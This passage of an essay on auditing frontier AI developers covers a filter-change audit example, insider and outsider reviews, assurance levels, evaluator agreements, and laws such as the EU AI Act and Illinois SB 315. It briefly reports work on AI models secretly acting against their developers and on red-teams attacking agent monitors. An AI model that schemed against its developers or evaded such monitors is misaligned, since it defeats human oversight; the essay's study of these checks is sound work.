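| Possible harm | The model gives dangerous answers that the release tests assumed the filter would block |
| Recommendation | Create a four-hour emergency assessment, and have the software reject any filter change without an approval |
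| Management response | Agreed. The head of engineering will finish this by 31 March |

In April the head of engineering reports that the work is complete. The auditors sample 20 new filter changes and find that all were approved, but four were approved by the engineer who made them. The chief audit executive tells the board that the finding is still open. The board could accept the risk and record that decision in its minutes, but it chooses to pay for a second reviewer at night. When the auditors retest again in July and find no self-approvals, they raise the score to 2.

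### For and against insiders

Only people with wide access could have done that audit. An outsider given the safety team's list would have seen 212 tidy entries but none of the nine changes that mattered. Insiders can also return in April and July without negotiating a new contract each time.

Insiders may also be faster. Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers from its models, on 14 August. METR published reviews of two sections, one 67 days after the report and the other 83 days after it. A developer that releases a model every 110 days would have the next one nearly ready by then.

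Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved third parties. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. Insiders can leak secrets too, but the developer has already had to secure itself against its own staff.

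The main argument against insiders is that they depend on the company they are grading. Reporting to the board protects the chief audit executive from an angry head of engineering, but much less so if the founder dominates the board. Junior auditors may also hope to move into a better-paid engineering job at the same company. A team that gives management of change a 1 just before a big release could expect pressure to raise it to a 2, and could easily use the argument about 96% to justify doing so.

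The staff whom a developer's own auditors interview also have jobs to lose. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post from November 2026, thezvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell any auditor. Internal auditors wouldn't necessarily hear more than external ones. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management, but also warn that employees may censor themselves.

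Few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Those who do are easiest to find on the developer's own safety team, but as auditors they would be grading controls they had helped to build. A cooling-off period, during which new auditors don't examine their old work, reduces this problem but makes the shortage worse. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. A young company can also start with outsiders. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and was doing most of the work itself by 2024.

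Secrecy is a harder problem. If a developer announces that its own auditors gave it a 3, readers can't tell whether the auditors were strict or whether the developer would have announced a 1.

### Reviews by outsiders

In a third-party compliance review, someone independent checks whether a developer follows its own frontier safety framework. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions, from "minimalist" to "comprehensive". In the minimalist version, a big accounting firm reads the policies and organisation charts, and the developer tells the public only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, the firm works with technical experts to turn the framework into a detailed list of controls and check each one using interviews, logs and code. The developer publishes a summary and delays certain releases or training until it complies in the most important areas.

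The minimalist version has almost no value to outsiders, because a developer that failed its review could make the same announcement as one that passed. It might still help a board that has never had any check.

A compliance review also can't show whether the framework is any good. A developer that has promised only to consider a pause can comply by discussing one. With a compliance review alone, a developer could improve its result by promising less. Homewood and colleagues propose a separate "adequacy review" to assess whether a framework would keep risks low enough.

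*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders examine the developer's whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. These auditors would judge the developer against the law and the industry's best practice as well as its own promises. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the proposal.

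Their main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for describing how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company tells the auditors | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
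| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still and wider coverage | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL grades the audit, whereas an element score grades the developer. A score of 1 out of 4 for management of change in an AAL-2 audit would be convincing evidence of a weakness, while a 4 in an AAL-1 audit would be a good result based on weaker evidence.

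Suppose that half of all developers manage change well, and that an audit gives 90% of these a high score. If $f$ is the share of the badly run developers that also get a high score, then the chance that a high-scoring developer really does manage change well is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5f}$$

Suppose half of AI developers are well run, and a weak audit and a strong audit each give 90% of those a good score. If the weak audit also gives a good score to 60% of the badly run developers, a developer that scores well on it has a 60% chance of being well run. If the strong audit gives a good score to only 10% of the badly run developers, the chance is 90%. Anyone relying on a good score should therefore trust it much more if it comes from the strong audit.

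Companies may advertise "AAL-2" as though it were a safety score, so auditors should always publish the level next to the scores. The levels may have the same reliability problems as the scores, because nobody has yet shown that two experts would assign the same level to the same audit.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. In the earlier example, the auditors' score of 2 would lapse if the developer moved filter changes to a new team. This seems right for AI, because a score with a date on it still looks valid long after the company has reorganised.

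### What developers had done by November 2026

Developers' published frameworks show little sign of internal audit, although Microsoft's is covered by the company's existing audit department. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance over developers' governance or compliance with their frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to make someone responsible for such assurance, but they can choose who does the work.

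Anthropic has come closest to combining insiders with outsiders. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the risk of the company's models acting against human intentions and contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. One of Anthropic's own teams and an outside organisation, METR, reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews. However, they checked only the report's argument and did not audit how the company manages safety.

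The two reviews weren't fully independent either. METR (2025) had access to the insiders' draft as well as the unredacted report, written answers and interviews with staff. Reading the draft probably saved time and revealed problems that METR might have missed. But if METR had agreed with the draft, nobody could have told how much of the agreement came from reading it. Outsiders testing insiders' judgement should write down their own before reading anyone else's, for the same reason that auditors on the same team should.

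METR can disagree with a company that gives it access. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its assessment of the risks from automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse, and that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR had seen a draft internal review in that case too.

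METR also lists two completed exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. They found new weaknesses at both companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk that agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes.

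The pledges of September 2026 went further. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A month later six METR employees had desks and laptops at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can redact certain narrow kinds of information, and METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much.

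Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. Anthropic concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They will study its models and safeguards in detail, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI connects the work to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. Here is how the agreements compare with an audit of the company:

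| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months. They can't publish what staff tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
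| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi argues that this falls well short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can speak only to some of its staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, which is the main thing an organisational audit would do. The agreements are still useful, because Apollo's work on whether OpenAI would notice a disobedient model is close to a system-level audit. But a signed agreement isn't a completed assessment, and OpenAI has made a smaller commitment than the one Altman announced.

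### A board to set the standards

All these reviewers have had to work out their own methods. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed standards would make things worse, because developers would face many inconsistent sets of rules that soon went out of date. Their example is ChatGPT, which gained new underlying models, image recognition and image generation within about a year. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the methods, like the boards that set accounting rules. They also want auditors to examine how a company develops its models, since some dangers, such as tampering with the training data, can be impossible to see in the finished product.

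A board would be good at settling questions like what counts as a change, and it could update the answer within weeks when, for example, developers started giving agents internet access. It could also collect auditors' separate scores and rewrite any anchor they kept disagreeing on.

But Manheim and colleagues go too far in calling fixed standards harmful. Assessing a change before making it was good advice for chemical plants decades ago and will still be good advice for the next model. Frequent revisions also make scores harder to compare over time, since a developer's score could fall from 3 to 2 only because the board had rewritten the anchor. Auditors could avoid confusion by scoring the same evidence under both versions in the year of a change. The companies the board is meant to check might also come to influence it, especially if most people who understand frontier models have worked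 for one of those companies. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of capture has happened in other industries.

Standards alone don't ensure that auditors apply them properly. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects the accountants of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Combining the two proposals would make sense while there are few developers and auditors, because separate bodies would compete for the same experts.

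### Insiders score often, outsiders re-score a sample

The most practical arrangement is for a developer's internal auditors to score every element several times a year and for outsiders to rescore some of them. The board would get frequent scores, and the public would learn from the outside checks how far to trust them.

Suppose the insiders score 12 elements and overrate three of them. If the outsiders choose four elements at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the three is

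$$1 - \frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}} = 1 - \frac{126}{495} \approx 75\%$$

If the insiders overrate only one element, the chance is 33%. Outsiders should therefore always re-score management of change and any other element whose failure the rest of the system couldn't make up for, and choose the others at random.

Honest auditors often disagree by a grade, so a single difference between two scores proves little. The average difference over several elements is more informative. Suppose that chance differences between insiders and outsiders follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grade. Insiders would then average at least half a grade more generous by luck about 16% of the time with four re-scored elements, but only about 2% of the time with 16. A developer that re-scored four elements a year would need four years to reach 16 and show whether its auditors were too generous,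 while one that re-scored four a quarter would need one year.

An outside check on a developer's own auditors works only if those auditors submit their scores before anyone knows which elements the outsiders will choose, and if the outsiders pick their own files and interviewees. The outsiders should also publish the average difference between the two sets of scores. If a developer's auditors have been half a grade too generous in the past, readers can take half a grade off their next scores.

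Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so they could pick outsiders as generous as their own staff, and the average difference between the two groups' scores would then be close to zero. A standards board could prevent this by assigning the outsiders itself, as the researchers did for the factories in Gujarat. The hard part would be finding enough qualified people who don't already work with the developer they would check.

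## What must the law provide before an audit binds a developer?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access voluntarily, and either company could withdraw it. An audit is binding if the developer must undergo it and an adverse result has a legal consequence. Aviation regulators have been able to impose such audits for years. Only one of the main AI laws in the United States and the European Union requires regular audits of the developer, and those start in 2028.

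### Seven conditions

In the earlier example, a developer's engineers loosened a safety filter nine times without a risk assessment. The developer's own auditors gave management of change a 1 out of 4, and the board paid for a fix. If the board had preferred to do nothing, the score would have made a difference only if the law met seven conditions.

The law must require the developer to maintain a safety management system and to undergo audits of it. If the law required only the audits, a developer with no procedure for assessing changes would break no rule, and a low score would just be the auditors' opinion. If it required only the system, nobody outside the company would have to check whether staff used it. Voluntary audits are not an adequate substitute for required ones, because the developers most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well.

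The criteria need legal status and must be precise enough to apply. If the law required "appropriate" assessment of changes, the filter team's manager could argue that a bug fix needs none, and a court might agree. But precise rules go out of date sooner, so someone needs the power to revise them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that US agencies can't rewrite binding rules at will. They have to consult the public and give reasons, which is slow but makes it harder for the regulated companies to shape the rules in private.

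Auditors also need access to records and people. If the developer had handed over only the safety team's list, its auditors would have missed all nine changes, and without interviews they wouldn't have learned the cause.

Auditors must be competent and independent. An auditor who didn't understand the filter might have grouped the nine changes with the harmless ones that affected page layout, and one who wanted next year's contract might have done so deliberately. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat gives a legislature good reason to settle who chooses the auditor and who pays.

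The law must state what happens after an adverse result. Otherwise the developer can publish the auditors' report without fixing the problems they found. The consequence could be a fine, a deadline for correction, or a ban on new releases until the auditors have retested.

A developer that faces a penalty because of an audit needs written reasons and a right of appeal. Without written reasons, an appeal body can't tell whether the auditors misread the evidence. The law should also settle whether the penalty applies during the appeal, since a developer that releases a model every 110 days could replace the model before the appeal ends.

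Lastly, the law should protect candid internal findings. The auditors' report on the filter team is useful to the board, but it is also a written admission that the developer broke its own rules. If a prosecutor could use it to seek a fine, the developer's lawyers would probably advise the auditors to write less. But complete secrecy would let a company hide embarrassing facts by putting them in an audit report. A reasonable compromise is to protect the auditors' report but not the underlying records, and to reduce penalties for breaches that the developer reports and fixes itself.

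Only the duty and the consequence are needed to make an audit binding. The other five conditions determine whether its results are accurate and fair enough to deserve legal force.

### Suspending an airline's certificate

An airline can't legally carry passengers without an operating certificate, so a regulator that can suspend the certificate has strong leverage over the airline. The Canadian Aviation Regulations require airlines to have a safety management system, and the Aeronautics Act lets officials enter premises to audit compliance. Under Transport Canada's 2005 guide, if an airline scores below 3 on any required element, officials have 30 or 90 days to accept a correction or suspend the certificate.

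Section 7.1 of the Act lets the minister suspend a certificate if the holder no longer meets the qualifications or conditions that apply to it, and the guide uses almost the same words. The score itself isn't the legal ground for suspension, but because a 3 represents the minimum in the regulations, a lower score is evidence that the airline has broken a particular rule. The assessors' form also has one column for each element's score and another for whether the element complies with the regulations. An airline that appealed could therefore argue about whether it had a process for checking corrective measures, which is easier to settle than whether its risk management deserved a 2 or a 3.

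The minister must notify the airline of the suspension and explain the grounds. The airline can ask the Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada, which is independent of the department, to review the decision. The tribunal can confirm the suspension or send the matter back to the minister. The guide also separates the assessment from any decision to act on it, which should make it easier for assessors to grade an airline without worrying about grounding it.

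Canadian aviation therefore meets six of the conditions fairly well. It does less to protect candid findings. An airline needs a policy of not punishing staff who report hazards, but the scoring rules make no allowance for an airline whose own auditors found the weakness first.

The power to suspend has outlasted the 2005 scoring rules. It comes from the Act, so it doesn't depend on any particular method of scoring. Under Transport Canada's later surveillance procedures, inspectors classify individual findings as minor, moderate or critical and follow them up through corrective action plans. The 2005 scheme is best treated as a worked example of how to connect a grade to a legal power, not as a description of Canadian practice in 2026.

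Suspension is such a severe penalty that officials may hesitate to use it. Grounding a big airline strands its passengers and could bankrupt the company. An AI regulator would have the same problem if hospitals and banks relied on a developer's models. A deadline for correction gives officials a step to take before suspension.

AI developers have no operating certificate to lose, so the nearest equivalent would be a power to stop releases. Khan contrasts two proposals from June 2026. Anthropic's proposal, modelled on aviation, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's would require a federal body to evaluate each model before release but wouldn't let it block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

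### Offshore audits without a grade

American rules for offshore oil and gas show that an audit can have legal force without a score. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the federal government required offshore operators to have a safety and environmental management system. A 2013 revision required them to use accredited outside auditors. Operators must have an audit at least every three years and send the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the report and a plan for correcting any deficiencies.

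The rules don't require auditors to grade anything. If the regulator decides that an operator's system falls short, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, seek civil penalties or start proceedings to disqualify the company as an operator. Any dispute is therefore about a specific deficiency, such as a missing hazard analysis, rather than whether the system should have scored a 2 or a 3.

This approach has drawbacks. Without grades, the regulator can't easily rank operators for extra inspections. The auditors are also less independent than in Canada, where government officials do the assessing. Offshore operators choose their own auditors, and the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety, which accredits those auditors.

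### How the AI laws compare

None of the main AI instruments prescribes graded scores for safety management. They differ a good deal in what outsiders have to examine:

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | What outsiders examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Mostly models. The European Commission can also judge whether a developer has met its duties |
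| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing, unless the developer arranges it |
| California's SB 813 | Takes effect in January 2027 | AI systems and models, if the developer volunteers |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing directly. It creates a register of auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing, unless the developer arranges it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework |
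| White House Accord | A voluntary promise | Whether the company's controls work as intended |

The next table shows which of the seven conditions each instrument meets. "Partly" means an instrument has some of what is needed, or has it for something other than an audit, such as a fine for breaking a published framework. A dash means the question doesn't arise, because no audit result has legal force.

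| Instrument | Duty | Criteria | Access | Auditors | Consequence | Reasons and appeal | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| SB 53 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| SB 813 | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | – | – |
| AB 1405 | No | No | No | Partly | No | – | – |
| RAISE Act | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
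| SB 315 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | Partly | No | – | – |

The EU has the strongest sanctions. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require safeguards, and it can also have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. But the Commission decides when to examine developers, so one could go unexamined for years.

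The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance in other ways. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate each new model unless it is similar to one already known to be safe. The recommended period of access is 20 working days. An evaluator could examine a model thoroughly without learning whether anyone had assessed the changes made after release.

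California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train a model, with stricter rules for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can be fined if they don't. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the law doesn't require an independent check of the summaries. Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as similar, though it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents rather than 15 days.

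California's two newer laws deal with the supply of auditors. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the governor approved SB 813 on 9 September. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. It sets up independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise and use credible methods. It also sets up working groups to identify safety standards. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 adds a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. California will therefore be able to recognise good auditors, but it will not require developers to hire them. Illinois requires audits but has no system for accrediting auditors. It could reduce this problem by recognising California's auditors before its own audits start.

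The White House Accord has the least legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. The companies promise to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that makes sure any problems are fixed.

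On paper this is close to the combination of internal and external audit described earlier. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that ignored it might face embarrassment, or perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers. The text leaves open the possibility of making the promises law, so it may be more useful as a draft for legislation than as a control.

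### What the Illinois audits will require

Illinois comes closest to a binding audit of a developer's safety management. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes its law as largely modelled on those of California and New York. The main addition is a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise contrasts it with laws that rely on developers' own reports about themselves.

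Suppose the developer with the filter problem promises in its framework to assess risk before every change. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it would have to hire an auditor with experience employing experts in frontier model safety. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. These rules are useful, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and decide whether to rehire it. The Act doesn't require developers to rotate auditors.

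The auditor would have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, and that should cover the version history. The Act doesn't mention interviews, so it is unclear whether the auditor could insist on asking the engineers why they skipped the assessments. The developer could also restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. These limits may make sense when the material could help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for auditors to record their reasons or for anyone else to check their work.

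The audit report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's main section, which includes a duty to follow the developer's own framework. The Act doesn't define the phrase. The developer assessed about 96% of the changes that mattered, so one auditor might find substantial compliance and list the nine omissions as a deviation, while another might not find substantial compliance. Under the earlier rubric, the anchor settled the same question with a score of 1. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Khan observes that there are not yet methods for auditing frontier developers or certified people to apply them.

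Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It decides what to redact but must explain why and keep the original. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the report, but they too get only a redacted version. Confusingly, another section exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that they might have one. The regulators could judge the redactions much more easily if the law clearly entitled them to see the whole report.

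The Act has no penalty for an adverse audit. A developer can be fined for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general would have to sue and prove the breach, but could use the audit report to find evidence. The maximum fine for the nine missing assessments could be $25 million if a court counted them separately, but would be $1 million if it treated them as one violation. The lower amount is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to need an audit.

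The auditors must recommend improvements where they find deviations, but the developer has no duty to adopt them or even reply, so the same recommendation could appear every year. The developer also has no formal way to contest the report before publishing it, though it could defend itself in court against a fine.

The Act protects candour better than it provides for most other parts of the audit. Developers can't retaliate against staff responsible for managing severe risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. Auditors' notes that reach the state are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But the exemption for whistleblowers' reports refers to Section 30, apparently by mistake, since the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. The Act also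 doesn't prevent the attorney general from using a developer's internal audit as evidence against it.

Legislators could strengthen the law by building on an existing requirement. From January 2027, large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and those that fail to file one can be fined $1,000 a day. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. If the state refused to renew it until a developer had corrected serious audit findings, the statement would work much like an airline's operating certificate.

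Congress could also override the Illinois law before the first audit. OpenAI's proposal would replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal law that includes yearly audits. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before federal regulators had their methods and staff ready, neither system would be working. The Illinois Act provides for a gentler transition, in which a developer can comply by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

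### Who should judge whether a framework is good enough?

An Illinois auditor will judge compliance but will have little power to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. The Act requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten topics, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and securing its models against theft, but sets no minimum standard for those approaches. A developer that had promised to assess every change could amend its framework to cover only "significant" changes, publish a justification within 30 days and pass the next audit without changing its practices.

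The auditors must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. This goes further than checking individual promises. For example, an auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to stop the filter team. But the Act gives the auditor no basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that only the government should decide whether a developer's framework is adequate, by comparing it with minimum federal standards. Accredited private firms could eventually check whether developers follow their frameworks. The government would do both jobs at first because ARI thinks there is no healthy market for such auditors yet.

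There is a good democratic argument for having the government do the assessment. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice, and a firm paid by developers has no authority to make it. The main objection is that the government lacks many of the people and methods it would need. Khan thinks it could acquire them, and that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private industry.

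The division needn't be quite as strict as ARI suggests. Once the government has set a precise minimum, private auditors can report whether a framework meets it, and officials can make the final decision. Transport Canada's assessors similarly check whether an airline meets the conditions for a score of 3, but they don't decide what the minimum should be.

ARI would also have developers pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer and require auditors to rotate. In the final phase, two firms would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. If their conclusions differed markedly, a review would follow. Using two firms would make leniency easier to detect and would also produce the data on inter-rater reliability that AI audits lack.

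### What should trigger a penalty?

A penalty gives a score force, but it also makes a false score more valuable. Suppose a developer has a weakness that would cost $300,000 to fix, and a consultant could disguise it for $100,000. Auditors see through one disguise in ten. If a low score has no consequences, the developer has no reason to pay for the disguise. If a low score brings a $1 million fine, the expected cost of the disguise is

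$$\$100{,}000 + 0.1 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$200{,}000$$

which is less than the cost of the fix. The fine has turned an honest low score into a dishonest high one.

A $3 million fine would raise the expected cost of the disguise to $400,000, so a developer that cared only about money would fix the weakness. But if the fix cost $5 million, it would leave the weakness in place even if auditors caught every disguise, because it could accept the low score and pay the smaller fine.

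Tying penalties to the score lets the law penalise poor work that no specific rule prohibits, such as risk assessments that engineers complete on time but copy from each other. But a single disputed grade could then decide whether the developer pays. Auditors have agreed poorly in the few formal tests, so a developer could reasonably complain that a different team would have passed it. An auditor who knows that a 1 will cost a client $1 million may also find reasons to award a 2.

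A law can instead penalise specified failures, such as releasing a model before its safety tests finish, refusing access to auditors or falsifying a record. Auditors are much more likely to agree on whether these happened, and a court can rule on them without understanding the rubric. But lawmakers have to predict which failures will matter, and developers may concentrate on avoiding the listed ones. California and Illinois partly avoid having to predict failures by penalising breaches of the developer's own framework, though this gives developers a reason to promise less.

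The third option is to penalise the developer only for findings it fails to correct by a deadline. This makes openness much cheaper. In the earlier example, the weakness costs $300,000 to fix. If auditors who find it always make the developer fix it, an immediate $1 million fine brings the cost of openness to $1.3 million, while hiding the weakness has an expected cost of $230,000. The law would need an extra penalty of more than $10.7 million for deception to make openness cheaper. If the developer pays no fine for a weakness it corrects in time, openness costs $300,000 and hiding the weakness has an expected cost of $130,000, so the extra penalty needs to exceed only $1.7 million.

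If the law penalises only uncorrected findings, a developer can escape any penalty for a first offence by correcting it when caught. It could skip risk assessments until an auditor noticed, and by then someone might already have got past a weakened filter and obtained help building a weapon. Managers may also mark findings as closed without fixing the problem. The law must therefore require auditors to retest the control, and set higher penalties when the same failure returns.

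A sensible law would use all three triggers for different purposes. It would immediately fine developers for deception, obstruction and a short list of dangerous failures. For other weaknesses, it would set a deadline and penalise developers that hadn't fixed them by then. The score would mainly determine how soon the auditors return and how much they examine. A low grade would still take up the developer's time and money, but the burden would be much smaller than a large fine, so the developer would have less reason to fake a better grade.

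Under this law, the developer with the filter problem would have until 31 March to fix its procedure. When auditors found in April that engineers were approving their own changes, it would begin paying a daily fine until it passed the retest in July. If its engineers had deleted the nine changes from the version history, it would owe a much larger fine from the day the auditors found out.
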